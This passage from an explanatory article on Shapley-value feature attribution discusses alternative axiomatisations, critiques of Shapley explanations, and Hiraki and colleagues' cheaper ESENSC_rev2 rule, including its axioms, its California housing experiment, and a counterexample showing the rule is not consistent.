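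Hiraki and colleagues cite a theorem by Casajus that replaces consistency with differential marginality. Under this condition, if the difference between what two players add to every coalition of the other players is the same in two games, the difference between their values must also be the same in both games. Together with efficiency and the null-player axiom, this determines the Shapley value. The condition may suit users who mainly want to compare features, since it concerns the gap between two attributions, though it still involves comparing two games.

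### Do the axioms serve the purpose?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues raise the broader objection that the axioms' mathematical appeal does not make Shapley values suitable for what people want from explanations. They also argue that fixing the mathematical problems adds further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

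The objection is right about some purposes, such as finding out what would happen without the fever. But a score that can fall when every contribution rises is a poor guide to whether a new version of a model relies more on cough. Consistency is therefore a sensible requirement for comparing versions of a model, though this does not justify using Shapley values to find out what would happen without the fever.

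### A different set of axioms

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation for most models, but not for trees. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* takes on the order of T · L · D² steps, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and D is the greatest depth. Hiraki and colleagues propose ESENSC_rev2, a rule that needs less computation, works for any kind of model and has its own axioms.

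The rule uses only what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Let m_i be the average of these two contributions. Features for which both are zero get nothing, and the other K features get

φ_i = m_i + (v(N) − Σ_k m_k) / K

The second term divides the remainder equally among the features. With M features, this requires the values of 2M + 2 coalitions. For 16 features, that is 34 coalitions instead of 65,536.

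Hiraki and colleagues prove that this rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms, except when there are exactly three features. Their proof assumes that at least one feature has a nonzero first or last contribution. Two of the axioms are efficiency and the null-player axiom, and the third is a restricted form of differential marginality. The fourth gives each feature m_i whenever these averages add up to the total. The fifth allows attributions to depend only on the empty coalition, single features, coalitions that lack one feature, and the full coalition. This last axiom expresses a limit on computation, while the other four express ideas of fair credit.

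They tested the rule on California house prices, with a neural network and a tree-based model. The data had 8 features, and they added random features to reach 16, the most for which they could calculate exact SHAP values. For both models, the new rule came about as close to exact SHAP as a standard sampling method did, and closer than Kernel SHAP did. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, up to 512.

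These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset, and the extra features were noise. Hiraki and colleagues also point out that their error measure tends to shrink as features are added, because it averages over all features and many of the new ones get little credit.

Pintér's three-symptom game shows that the rule is not consistent. Headache adds nothing when it comes first or last, so the rule gives it 0, although it adds 1 to fever alone and 2 to cough alone.

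| Game | Rule | Fever | Cough | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shapley value | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Original | ESENSC_rev2 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Headache always adds a further 0.01 | Shapley value | 1 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Headache always adds a further 0.01 | ESENSC_rev2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

The extra 0.01 does not affect what fever and cough contribute, but the new rule lowers each one's attribution by a quarter of a point and raises headache's from 0 to 0.51. Adding eye colour as a fourth feature with no effect makes the theorem apply to the example and leaves these numbers unchanged.

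Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give zero to features that are not null players, but argue that the savings in computation justify this. Sampling estimates of SHAP are not guaranteed to satisfy SHAP's axioms exactly either. When exact values are impractical to compute, users can choose between sampling, whose error shrinks with more runs of the model, and the new rule, which needs no sampling or tuning but has a fixed error.
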